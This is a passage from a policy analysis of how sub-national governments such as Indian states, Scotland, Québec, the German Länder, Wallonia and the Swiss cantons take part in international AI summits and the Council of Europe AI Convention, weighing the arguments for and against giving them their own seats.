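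His two models for the council would give the states very different amounts of power. In the GST Council, which makes recommendations on India's goods and services tax, the national government has a third of the votes and the states share the rest. Decisions need three-quarters of the votes, so either the national government or a large enough group of states can block a proposal. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that the council's recommendations bind neither level of government, but both usually follow them. NITI Aayog only advises, although the chief ministers sit on its governing council. An AI council with votes like those in the GST Council would do more for the states than summit speeches. The national government's AI guidelines propose a central group to coordinate policy, but the government's published summary of them does not include the states in that group.

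### The state pavilions

The exhibition was the most visible part of the states' role. ThePrint's *Gujarat, UP, Bihar govts’ pavilions at India AI Summit* (2026) describes some of what they showed:

- Karnataka had software that registers a whole class's attendance from one group photograph.
- Bihar showed a voting app with face recognition, which it had tested in the 2025 municipal elections for elderly, disabled and migrant voters, among others.
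- Gujarat displayed a prototype for tracking stray cattle on roads.
- In Odisha's pavilion, a start-up showed cameras for a tiger reserve. Its staff said the cameras had caught more than 150 poachers.
- Uttar Pradesh gave space to a company whose software helps its police identify people by voice and face.

The exhibits show better than the speeches what states could add to international AI talks. State governments already use face recognition on schoolchildren and voters, so they should know something about how often it fails and who complains. The declaration's passage on trustworthy AI covers industry measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks in general terms, but not policing or schools. Exhibition stands are also a poor source of information about failures, because exhibitors want to impress visitors.

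The states competed for attention at an exhibition that had more than 300 pavilions, including 13 from abroad, and covered over 70,000 square metres. Modi's programme included a tour of the country pavilions with other world leaders, according to PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026).

For states that wanted investment, the trip was probably still worthwhile. The Hans India's *AP CM Chandrababu Attends India AI Impact Summit in Delhi* (2026) reported that Andhra Pradesh signed seven agreements on AI and quantum computing with companies including IBM. According to Lokmat Times, Karnataka's technology minister, Priyank Kharge, discussed Anthropic's plans for an office in Bengaluru, the state capital. Such agreements are often only statements of intent, but no state can show as much from the declaration. The states got publicity and business contacts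 from the summit and training labs from the conferences before it, but there is no good evidence that they influenced what the countries agreed.

### States governed by the opposition

Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) governed five of the seven states that hosted conferences, and an ally governed Meghalaya. Only Kerala, then under a Communist-led coalition, had a government opposed to Modi's. According to NeGD's *Regional AI Conference at Thiruvananthapuram*, an eighth conference was due in Telangana, which the opposition Congress party governs. In mid-January officials were still referring to eight conferences, but only seven were held, none of them in Telangana. The inclusion group's meeting in Hyderabad, where a Telangana official spoke, may have replaced the Telangana conference. The national government does not seem to have explained the change.

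These numbers do not show much bias. Modi's opponents governed about eight of India's 28 states at the time, so their proportional share of the eight conferences would have been about two. The omission of Karnataka, also governed by Congress, is more surprising because Bengaluru is the centre of India's software industry. But Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh, governed by the BJP and an ally, also have large technology industries and were left out too.

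The opposition states that took part did not get obviously worse treatment either. UNI's *IndiaAI Mission, Kerala sign pacts to set up 30 Data & AI* (2026) reported that Kerala secured 30 data and AI labs, the same number as Madhya Pradesh. Karnataka's pavilion stood at the entrance to the exhibition, and Reddy had his own keynote.

The sharpest criticism from a state minister came from Kharge, who accused the organisers of throwing out innovators they had invited and called the summit a "PR stunt", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI summit a PR stunt, innovators thrown out* (2026). He objected to the treatment of exhibitors, and as a Congress politician he had a reason to embarrass the national government. There is no well-documented complaint from a state government that the summit had overlooked it.

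Kharge had a stronger complaint about official travel abroad, for which state ministers need clearance from the national government. In June 2025 it refused him clearance for a trip to the United States to seek investment. South First's *‘Weren’t there to play dandiya’* (2025) reported that he called this political bias against states governed by the opposition. The government reportedly cleared the trip a few days later, after the refusal had become public. State ministers didn't need clearance to attend the New Delhi summit, but they will need it for Geneva in 2027, even to speak at a side event.

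## European regions and the first AI treaty

The AI Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. A country that ratifies it must apply its rules to the AI that public authorities use. In most federations the states or provinces run many of those authorities, so a central government that joins may be making promises about services it does not control.

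The treaty is less strict with private companies than with public authorities. The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) lets each country choose between applying the treaty's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces successive drafts and concludes that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. It therefore places stronger obligations on a province's schools and hospitals than on the developers of frontier AI.

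### What the federal clause allows

A treaty normally applies to the whole of a country's territory. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights explicitly extends to all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions". The AI Convention is more lenient. Its federal clause, Article 33, adjusts a federation's duties where its units, rather than the central government, hold the power to carry them out.

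To use the convention's federal clause, a federation has to make a reservation, a formal statement that limits what it is agreeing to, when it signs or ratifies. It can then take on the convention's duties in a way "consistent with its fundamental principles" on the relationship between the central government and the constituent units. The convention permits no other reservation. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), any resulting variation has to rest on the constitution or on other fundamental principles and practices. A government therefore could not invent a new limit on its powers to escape a duty.

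The central government itself gets no relief, and has to apply the whole convention to its own departments and agencies.

Where a provision falls within the units' jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government must also inform them of it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Article 33 does not make this duty depend on the reservation, so it arguably also applies to a federation that never made one. But the duty begins only when the convention binds the country, long after the negotiations, and the units can ignore the advice.

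The drafters cited the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty as a precedent. That treaty bars a federation from using its reservation to "exclude or substantially diminish" its duties on criminal law, but the AI Convention has no equivalent limit. Five of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that joined the negotiations were federations (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States), which may help explain the looser wording. The drafters said they aimed to let as many countries as possible join.

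Under the clause, Québec would keep its power to make law but lose some of its bargaining power. The *Labour Conventions* ruling gives the Canadian government a reason to consult the province before ratifying, but with the reservation, a refusal by Québec would no longer put Canada in breach. Ottawa could ratify first and send Québec its favourable opinion afterwards.

### Signatures and ratifications

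By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The convention is not yet in force and will take effect only three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states.

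The EU's ratification would count towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 member states all belong to the Council, but the EU has decided to join the treaty on behalf of them all. Unless that changes, the three ratifications have to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

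The United States, Canada and Switzerland all signed without making the federal reservation. They can still make it when they ratify.

### AI and benefits decisions in a US state

The convention's explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could affect human rights. Between 2013 and 2015, for example, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases and found that more than 90 per cent of the accusations were wrong. An older program that followed fixed rules might fall outside the convention's definition of AI, but a modern system doing the same job would probably fall within it.

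Suppose that the United States had ratified the convention with the federal reservation, and that a state agency used AI to decide who kept their unemployment benefit. The relevant duties are in Articles 14 to 16, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce. In outline, they require a country to have measures so that:

- people affected by a decision can get enough information to contest it
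- they can complain to a competent authority
- where appropriate, they know they are dealing with an AI system and not a person
- someone assesses the system's risks and, where appropriate, tests it before its first use

If a federal body such as the Social Security Administration used the system, all of this would apply, with or without the reservation. If a state agency used it, Congress could not order the state legislature to pass safeguards, under the same rule that decided *Murphy v. NCAA*, or order state officials to administer a federal scheme. The federal government would have to send the state the relevant articles and recommend them. If the state declined, the United States would probably not be in breach. Hiring a company to run the system would not change this, since the convention treats private bodies acting for a public authority in the same way as the authority itself.

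Without the reservation, the United States would owe these duties for state agencies too. If a state refused to comply, the United States would be in breach, as it was because of Arizona's conduct in the LaGrand case.

It is harder to say how much the reservation would excuse. The federal government already funds the administration of state unemployment insurance on the condition that states give a fair hearing to people whose claims they deny. Congress could add AI safeguards to these conditions, but Article 33 does not settle whether it would have to. The United States could argue that American federalism leaves Congress free to decide when to attach such conditions. Other countries could reply that the reservation covers only what a central government has no power to do. The explanatory report gives this reply some support, because the drafters justified the clause by referring to central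 governments that may lack the constitutional power to carry out a treaty. *Missouri v. Holland* also supports it, since under that decision a treaty can widen what Congress may regulate.

The convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means, so a court might not decide the point. Its Conference of the Parties, where the countries that have joined will meet, can only make recommendations.

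A claimant in that state would still have some protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the Constitution entitles people to a hearing before a state cuts off their welfare payments. Countries can count such existing law towards their duties under the convention. The convention would add most on documentation, risk assessment and testing, where a state with no AI law may have few rules.

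All this is some way off. The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration has given no sign of wanting to ratify it.

### What the convention offers Scotland

The UK cannot use Article 33, which is open only to "a federal State". It does not need to, because Westminster can legislate for Scotland on any subject and UK ministers can act against Scottish breaches of international obligations. If the UK ratified the convention for the whole country, the treaty would cover Scottish public bodies in full.

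Scotland's benefits agency, Social Security Scotland, answers to Scottish ministers and pays disability benefits and a weekly payment for children in poorer families. If it used AI to decide claims, Scottish ministers would have to make sure it complied with the convention, whereas a US state could decline to act. The convention would not require the UK government to tell Scottish ministers what it contains, because that duty is part of the federal clause. When the UK signed in September 2024, the government said it would work with the devolved administrations on implementation, but this was a political promise.

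Article 32, which lets a country specify the territories to which the convention applies, may be more useful. Ukraine has used it to exclude the areas under Russian occupation. The explanatory report says that excluding part of a country without a valid reason would defeat the purpose of the convention, but it gives different legal systems as an example of a valid reason. Scotland has its own legal system, so the UK could make a plausible case for excluding it. The UK government would make that decision, though, and the Scottish Government has no obvious reason to want an exclusion, since it has said it wants to move closer to EU rules on AI.

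The Scottish Government could more usefully ask the UK to ratify the AI Convention for Scotland first. The idea is probably unworkable, because UK ministers would have to explain why a human rights treaty protected people in Edinburgh and not in London. It does have a precedent from 2003, when the UK ratified a Hague convention on the protection of adults who cannot look after their own interests, but only for Scotland. That subject was largely devolved, whereas much of the AI Convention is not, because data protection and most equality law are reserved. The Scottish Parliament therefore could not fill every gap on its own, though UK statutes that already apply in Scotland might meet many of the convention's duties.

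As of October 2026 the UK had made no territorial declaration, and it can still make one when it ratifies.

### Germany and the Lindau Agreement

Neither Article 32 nor Article 33 gives regional governments a say before the country commits itself to a treaty, but some European constitutions do. Germany's 16 states, the Länder, legislate on schools and most policing. If the federal government consents, they can make treaties on the subjects they legislate on. The Länder and the federal government have never agreed on whether the federal government can also make treaties on subjects that belong only to the Länder.

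Germany's federal government and the Länder set aside their dispute over treaty-making powers in the Lindau Agreement of 1957. The federal government negotiates, but where a treaty touches the exclusive powers of the Länder, it is supposed to get their agreement before committing Germany. A standing commission of Länder officials reviews treaties while the text can still change. The Länder accept a single national negotiator and get something close to a veto in return. A treaty on AI in public services, including schools and police forces, is a natural candidate for this procedure.

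But Germany will not ratify the AI Convention, so the Länder will have no ratification to approve. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from EU countries and is separate from the Council of Europe, decided that "only the Union should become a party" to the convention (*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). The ministers reasoned that the convention overlaps so heavily with the EU AI Act and other EU laws that joining it could affect those laws. In such cases only the EU has the power to conclude a treaty. The EU will implement the convention through the AI Act and other EU legislation.

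The Länder therefore had to exert their influence earlier, while the EU was writing the AI Act. They could do this through the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal parliament where Länder governments sit. The federal government must take the Bundesrat's opinions on EU proposals into account, and must give them decisive weight when a proposal mainly concerns the legislative powers of the Länder. If it mainly concerns their exclusive powers over schools, culture or broadcasting, a Länder minister speaks for Germany in Brussels. The AI Act would have been hard to fit into that last category because, although it classifies software that marks exams or allocates school places as high-risk, most of it is about products on the EU market.

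The Bundesrat also had a part in the German law that implements the AI Act. The government submitted the bill to it on 13 February 2026 as "particularly urgent", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government submitted Act for the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). That label allows the government to send a bill to the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, after three weeks instead of the usual six, even if the Bundesrat has not commented. The Bundestag adopted the bill on 11 June and it took effect on 29 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Parliament adopted Act for the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). By then EU law, which applies directly in every member state, had fixed the main duties, so the Länder could argue about which German authorities would enforce the rules but not about most of their content.

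### Belgium and the Walloon hold-up

Belgium's regional governments have more power over treaties than the German Länder. Since 1993, Belgium's regions and language communities have been able to make treaties on any subject on which they can legislate. The regions deal with matters such as employment services and housing, and the communities with education and culture. When a treaty covers both federal and regional subjects, the regional governments concerned must agree before Belgium signs it, and their parliaments must approve it before Belgium ratifies it.

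Wallonia, Belgium's mainly French-speaking southern region, used this power in October 2016 against the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Every EU country had to sign, and Belgium could not sign without Wallonia's consent. On 14 October the Walloon parliament, which represents about 3.6 million people, voted against giving it. The region's leader, Paul Magnette, objected above all to the special tribunals in which foreign investors could bring claims against governments, and wanted more protection for farmers. The EU and Canada had to postpone the signing ceremony planned for 27 October.

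They signed three days later, after Belgium's governments had agreed on a joint declaration. Wallonia obtained a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the investment tribunals were lawful, along with written assurances on how the parties would interpret the agreement, but the text itself did not change. The court approved the tribunals in 2019. These were modest gains from a threat that nearly sank an agreement seven years in the making, but they were far more than any sub-national government is known to have obtained from an AI summit.

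If Belgium had to ratify the AI Convention, several of its parliaments would probably have to approve it, because regional bodies use AI too. The Flemish public employment service, for example, already uses machine learning to estimate which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. But the EU decided to join alone, so neither Belgium nor Germany has to ratify the convention. Belgium's regional governments could still help form its position in the Council of the European Union. If they disagree, Belgium abstains, and one abstention is not enough to block a decision that needs only a qualified majority.

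The Belgian model is limited to treaties that member states must also join. Wallonia could hold up the trade agreement because the EU had treated it as one of these. EU institutions can avoid regional vetoes when a treaty falls entirely within the EU's own powers, and more AI treaties will do so as the EU passes more AI law.

The regions could still gain a say in whether the treaty is ratified. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The conference has to adopt its voting rules by consensus, so a single country outside the EU could block this. If that happens, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. Germany and Belgium would then have to ratify the treaty themselves, and their rules on regional consent would apply.

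Until then, each member state can send one representative to accompany the Commission at the conference. The decision does not prevent Germany from sending a Länder official or Belgium from sending a Walloon one, but Belgium's six governments have to share one place.

### Switzerland's cantons

Switzerland is outside the EU and will ratify the convention itself. Its constitution lets the federal government make treaties on any subject, including those that belong to the 26 cantons, and the cantons must then carry them out. The federal government must inform the cantons fully and in good time, and consult them, when it prepares foreign-policy decisions that affect their powers or essential interests. When their powers are affected, their views carry particular weight and they take part in the negotiations "in an appropriate manner".

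Switzerland's cantons run most schools, hospitals and police forces, so the AI Convention affects them. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, announced that it would ratify the convention and amend Swiss law accordingly (Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025)). Switzerland signed the convention six weeks later. The Swiss Federal Chancellery says the bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and gives the end of 2026 as the date for public consultation. The consultation has since been postponed to spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

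The cantons have a constitutional right to be invited to that consultation, so their main formal opportunity to contribute is still to come. The federal justice office planned a working day on implementation for 27 October 2025, with discussion groups on separate topics (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025). A year later the Federal Council reviewed the first results, which include plans for an inventory of public authorities' AI uses and their risks (Inside IT, *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln*, 2026).

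The federal government had already decided in principle to ratify, so the consultation will mostly be about how to do it. The cantons have a stronger power than consultation, because any eight of them can demand a national referendum on a treaty that requires new federal laws, as this one appears to. They have almost never used this right and have shown no sign of objecting to the convention. But the possibility gives the federal government a reason to listen to them that the UK government does not have with Scotland.

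Switzerland also needs the federal clause less than the United States or Canada does. The clause is meant for sub-national governments that can refuse to act, and Swiss cantons are legally required to carry out treaties.

The cantons' role in the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, is less clear. The Federal Council has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says she will help shape the summit's direction and possible results. The canton of Geneva has no published role in preparing the declaration, but it has practical and commercial interests in the event. Policing is a cantonal task, so Geneva will presumably provide much of the security. GGBA's *Geneva to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, a notice from an agency that promotes western Switzerland to investors, links the summit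 to the canton's innovation plan and to an AI health centre it is developing with Geneva's university hospitals.

A canton that wanted a say in the text could rely on the constitution, which requires the federal government to consult cantons on foreign-policy decisions, including those that do not involve treaties. A declaration with specific commitments on AI in schools or policing would probably trigger this requirement. If the text were as general as the one from New Delhi, the federal government could reasonably answer that it does not affect cantonal powers.

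### The two European bodies of regions

European regions also have two bodies that represent them, though neither can block a law or a treaty. The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, part of the Council of Europe, brings together elected local and regional politicians from the Council's 46 member states. The European Committee of the Regions advises the EU's institutions.

The Congress, the Council of Europe's assembly of regions, adopted a report in 2022 on "smart" cities and regions that urged authorities to respect human rights when they use digital technology, including AI. The convention, which the Council of Europe was then starting to negotiate, had a similar subject, but there is no evidence that the Congress changed its text. In the explanatory report, the drafters listed the documents they had taken into account, including four decisions and recommendations by governments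 and international organisations, the EU AI Act, the G7's principles and a series of resolutions from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. They listed nothing from the Congress, but they cited the Bletchley Declaration as an inspiration, although no sub-national governments took part in the summit that produced it.

Informal influence is still possible. The drafters wrote that "relevant Council of Europe bodies" took part in the negotiations, along with 68 observers from civil society and industry, and the Congress may have been one of those bodies. The detailed drafting took place in confidential sessions, and Stoyanova found that the public documents from the full meetings do not show individual countries' positions. This makes it hard to trace particular wording to anyone, including the national governments.

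In its December 2021 opinion on the proposed EU AI Act, the Committee of the Regions complained that the European Commission's draft did not refer to local and regional authorities, although many of them would have to comply with it. The final Act allows regional or local "sandboxes", supervised schemes in which developers can test AI systems before putting them on the market. The European Parliament had asked for this during the negotiations. The change fits the Committee's complaint, but there is no good evidence that the Committee's opinion persuaded members of the Parliament, who had their own reasons for wanting more test schemes.

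The Committee had even less of a role in the AI Convention. The EU needed the European Parliament's consent to ratify it, which the Parliament gave in March 2026, but the EU did not have to ask the Committee.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lost their places on the Committee of the Regions when the UK left the EU. They are still represented in the Congress, where members of the devolved parliaments sit in the UK delegation alongside local councillors. Scottish ministers have no seat in the Congress, although they would have to apply the convention in Scotland's hospitals and schools.

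## The arguments for and against a seat, tested on the cases

There is no record of a sub-national government holding its own seat in the talks on an AI summit declaration or the AI Convention. The table compares what these governments sought with what they got. It includes the EU–Canada trade agreement because regions and provinces had more influence on it than any is known to have had on international AI talks.

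| Case | What it sought | What it got | Legal basis | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, Bletchley 2023 | Places at the summit | A preparatory roundtable and late talks with the minister | International relations are reserved; a non-binding concordat promises consultation | UK government |
| Québec, Global Partnership on AI, from 2020 | A formal role | A place within Canada's representation | A protocol with Ottawa | Both governments |
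| Québec, Paris 2025 | Support for French-language culture | Attendance in an unclear capacity | None specific to AI summits | France or Ottawa |
| US states, all four summits | No known request | No known role | No right to make treaties or join delegations | No known decision |
| Indian states, New Delhi 2026 | Mainly investment and publicity | Conferences, pavilions and speeches | Foreign affairs belong to the centre | Indian government |
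| Swiss cantons, AI Convention | No known separate request | Consultation, due in 2027 | A constitutional right to consultation | Swiss government |
| German Länder, AI Convention | No known separate request | No say on ratification | Only the EU will join | EU member states' ministers |
| Canadian provinces, EU trade agreement, from 2009 | A part in the negotiations | Places in the national delegation | No legal right | Ottawa, because the EU insisted |
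| Wallonia, EU trade agreement, 2016 | Changes to the agreement | Written assurances, after a veto | The Belgian constitution | Walloon parliament |

### Governments that must carry out a commitment

The most common argument for a seat is that a government that has to carry out a commitment should help write it. Canada's trade talks with the EU best support this argument. An earlier round collapsed in 2006, and the Europeans blamed the provinces, which control much of the public purchasing that European companies wanted to compete for. The EU then made the provinces' involvement a condition of new talks, as Paquin (2025) shows in *The Growing Influence of Provinces in Canada’s Trade Negotiations*, using a letter by Canada's trade minister.

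Provincial officials attended more than 275 meetings, and Québec submitted over 150 position papers. The officials could not speak in the formal sessions, but they could pass notes to the federal negotiators and ask for a break.

The argument holds only if there is a real commitment and the sub-national government has to carry it out. Both were true in the trade talks, and the second is often true of AI in public services. In 2019, governments below the centre, including cities, accounted for 76 per cent of public spending in Canada, 61 per cent in Switzerland and 48 per cent in the United States (OECD, 2021). But the Bletchley Declaration contained no real commitment for them to carry out.

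Fairness alone does not secure a seat for a sub-national government either. Hospitals and companies also have to carry out what countries agree, and nobody thinks this entitles each of them to a place in treaty talks. Provinces differ because they have elected legislatures, which may have to pass the necessary laws and may refuse. The EU cared about that power to refuse. The argument is therefore strongest for governments such as Québec's, which already have good legal protection. Scotland has a similar claim in fairness but much less leverage, because Westminster can legislate for it.

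Even the trade talks support a role short of a seat. The IRPP, a Montréal think tank, summarises a study by the political scientist Christopher Kukucha, who found that the provinces were present in the early stages but then acted as advisers rather than negotiators.

Two later negotiations suggest that the quality of consultation matters more than being present at the talks. When Canada joined the talks on a Pacific trade agreement, the provinces got a lot of information at the last minute, which an Ontario official called a "data dump". When Canada, the United States and Mexico renegotiated their trade agreement in 2017 and 2018, the federal government refused Québec's request for a place at the negotiating table, but it briefed the provinces daily and asked for their views. Paquin concludes that they had considerable influence.

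### Knowledge that the centre lacks

Sub-national governments have about a decade of experience making data and AI policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This is a reason to involve them only if their knowledge would be useful at the meeting and the central government does not already have it.

California now has a good claim to a seat on both counts, even on frontier AI, where sub-national governments usually have least to offer. Under SB 53, its emergency services office receives incident reports and risk summaries from frontier developers. No federal statute requires companies to send the same information to the federal government. State officials may therefore know of a near miss that federal officials have not heard about, and participants in a summit on frontier safety would want to know how often near misses happen.

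In 2023 the devolved governments had nothing similar to offer on frontier models, the main subject at Bletchley.

A government's knowledge can also reach a meeting without that government attending. From 2027 California's office must publish an annual summary of the incidents, with the companies' identities removed, which any foreign official can read. A minister's speech is a poor way to share what a government has learned from using AI in public services, because ministers rarely volunteer their failures. Officials from an Indian state that uses face recognition in schools would probably speak more frankly in a closed meeting with other officials. The argument from knowledge supports consulting officials or giving them places in expert groups, such as those of the Global Partnership on AI, but it does little to support a seat for a minister.

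### Electorates that want something different

A national delegation speaks for everyone in the country, including people whose elected sub-national government disagrees with it. The Scottish and UK governments disagree on AI. When the Scottish National Party MP Deidre Brock challenged Michelle Donelan over the Bletchley guest list, she also rejected the minister's "excuses for not introducing regulation more rapidly", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit Debate* (2023). The Scottish Government has since said it wants closer alignment with the EU AI Act, a view that a UK minister has little reason to put to a summit.

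The argument for a separate seat fails where the sub-national and national governments agree. Madhya Pradesh's most senior civil servant said that the state's AI priorities matched the Indian government's, so a state delegation with its own seat would have repeated India's points.

England also poses a problem, because it has about 84 per cent of the UK's population but no parliament of its own. If the three devolved governments had seats, Welsh voters would be represented by two governments and English voters by one. On hospitals and schools, the devolved governments can fairly reply that UK health and education ministers mostly run services in England alone, so a UK delegation could easily end up describing English policy. That reply does not work for frontier AI or national security, where UK ministers are responsible for the whole country.

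The strongest argument for a seat with a separate voice is that consultation may not be enough, because a national negotiator cannot be expected to argue for a position that the national government has rejected. The closest working model is Québec's arrangement at UNESCO, where its representative can speak to complement Canada's position. But the word "complement" was chosen carefully, and it would not obviously cover a speech that contradicted Ottawa.

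### Different laws as evidence

The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. By the same argument, governments can learn what works from each other's AI laws, and this may be worth the extra cost to companies of complying with different laws in different places.

California's SB 53 gave Congress a text to adapt, but it provides little evidence on whether such rules reduce risk. Large developers tend to follow the same safety procedures everywhere, so there are few similar companies outside the law to compare them with. Colorado's first AI Act provides even less evidence about results, because the legislature replaced it before it took effect.

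Public services are better suited to policy experiments. If one Indian state uses face recognition to take school attendance and a neighbouring state does not, researchers can compare error rates, costs and complaints.

None of this requires a seat. Laws and evaluations are usually public, and Congress borrowed from California without involving the state in drafting the bill. A summit that wanted the evidence could commission a review or invite the researchers.

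### One voice abroad

The main argument against a seat is that a country weakens itself when several governments speak for it. *Paradiplomacy*, a comparative study of sub-national governments' activities abroad, finds that some scholars think these activities can complement national foreign policy, while others think they can endanger its coherence.

Which school is right depends partly on what a government is doing abroad. Lecours (2008), in *Political Issues of Paradiplomacy*, distinguishes three layers: first economic promotion, then cooperation in fields such as education and technology, and finally political aims, often including recognition of a separate identity. Virtually every such government in the richer countries does economic promotion, but only a few pursue political aims. The Indian states that signed agreements with companies in New Delhi were doing economic promotion. California's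 memorandum with Denmark is mostly cooperation, and Québec does all three. A central government has little to fear from investment stands or technical exchanges, so the worry that a country will not speak with one voice is mainly about political aims.

In the United States, the idea is also a legal doctrine. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down a California tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax prevented the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade. But in 1994 it upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies, which foreign governments had opposed for years, because Congress had chosen not to stop it. The doctrine therefore protects Congress's right to decide whether the country must speak with one voice.

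Some legal scholars reject the doctrine that the country must always speak with one voice. The law professor Sarah Cleveland called it a myth in 2001. In *Remarks by Michael J. Glennon* (2019), Glennon used the same word and argued that the Constitution's text, later practice and the purposes of federalism all count against the doctrine. The Compact Clause gives him some support, since it implies that states may make agreements with foreign powers if Congress consents. These are legal arguments, though, and they do not show that speaking with several voices is wise.

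There is good evidence that foreign governments may exploit such divisions. The United Nations University article *New Actors on the Bloc* advises the EU to shift its environmental programmes from Brazil's federal government to regional ones if a less climate-friendly administration takes office. That may be good climate policy, but it is also what the Canadian government feared in 1968. A foreign government that disliked Washington's approach to AI could do the same with California.

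The same article includes a counter-example from South Africa, where the Western Cape's development work abroad supports national policy. Canada has also shown that many people can deliver one message. During the NAFTA renegotiation, Ottawa asked provincial premiers to lobby US governors and gave them shared talking points. Ontario's premier, Kathleen Wynne, met 37 governors, according to Paquin.

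Belgium's regional governments can block a national position, though Lecours reported in 2008 that this almost never forced the country to abstain. In 2016, however, Wallonia held up the trade agreement with Canada, so the risk was real, though rare. Counting abstentions also leaves out any concessions the other Belgian governments made to avoid them.

The one-voice argument is therefore strong against a separate seat for a government that intends to contradict its own country, but much weaker against a place in the national delegation, where members are expected to keep to an agreed line.

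### Who answers for a breach

Central governments argue that they alone should negotiate because international law holds them responsible for what their provinces do. In Canada, for example, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador expropriated the assets of AbitibiBowater, a forestry company, which then brought a claim under the North American trade agreement. The federal government paid the company C$130 million in 2010, as Nosal recounts for the NATO Association of Canada.

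Nosal doubts that the province would have behaved better if it had helped to negotiate the treaty, because a federal committee had already given the provinces a way to take part. Consultation evidently does not guarantee compliance with the current agreement either. Ontario and Québec were closely consulted on it, but in 2025 they responded to US tariffs by taking American alcohol off the shelves of their state-owned shops, which Paquin describes as a direct violation of the agreement.

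AI summits create no legal obligations that could be breached, so the argument has no force there. It applies to the AI Convention, but mainly to the question of who signs. A government that is liable for a province's breaches has good reason to keep the final decision, and equally good reason to find out beforehand what the province can and will do. The EU wanted Canada's provinces present at the negotiations for the second reason, because they were the most likely to cause a breach.

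### Small meetings on security

In front of hundreds of people, governments are unlikely to discuss how a model might help someone build a weapon. On the second day at Bletchley, a much smaller group agreed on state-led testing of new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately.

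This is a good reason for leaving out Scottish ministers, and it applied equally to most of the national governments at the summit, since 18 of the 28 countries are not on the list. The participants all had a close relationship with frontier developers or some capacity to test their models, and several were companies. Size alone would not be grounds for excluding a sub-national government that acquired a real role in frontier safety.

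Secrecy is not always an obstacle either. Under a 2010 executive order, US governors can receive classified information without the usual background investigation. California could share what it knows about incidents with a closed group of this kind, probably through an official attached to the US delegation.

The argument has almost no force for the larger and more open parts of the summits.

### Whether one admission invites many

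Organisers also worry about precedent. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the Bletchley summit, warned that having around 100 attendees meant "very tough decisions about invitations", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). If Scotland had a seat, Bavaria and Texas could ask for one too.

Nine of the 28 countries at Bletchley were federations. Italy, Spain and the UK were not, but they have regional or devolved governments that make law. The twelve countries have these first-level units:

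| Country | Units |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| Nigeria | 36 |
| India | 28 |
| Brazil | 26 |
| Switzerland | 26 |
| Italy | 20 |
| Spain | 17 |
| Germany | 16 |
| Canada | 10 |
| United Arab Emirates | 7 |
| Australia | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| **Total** | **245** |

This count leaves out capital districts and territories such as Nunavut in Canada. It includes the seven emirates, although hereditary rulers govern them. A looser definition that also included Kenya's 47 counties and France's 18 regions would bring the total to 310.

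Adding one representative for each of the 245 units would have raised attendance at Bletchley from about 150 to about 395, and 62 per cent of attendees would have represented sub-national governments. Giving every such government an equal right to a seat is unworkable at a meeting of this kind.

The result is very different if the places are inside national delegations. If each of the twelve countries had brought one extra person to speak for its states or regions, attendance would have risen 8 per cent, from 150 to 162. It would not have risen at all if that person had taken an existing place.

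Each country would then have the difficulty of choosing one person, who in the United States would have to represent all fifty states. Germany's Bundesrat, the US National Governors Association and Canada's Council of the Federation, where the premiers meet, could make that choice. But a governor chosen by all the others might represent California's views on frontier AI badly, because the governors' own principles differ so much from California's plans.

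It also matters how many governments would ask for a seat. As far as public records show, only the UK's three devolved administrations sought places at Bletchley, though others may not have asked because they expected a refusal.

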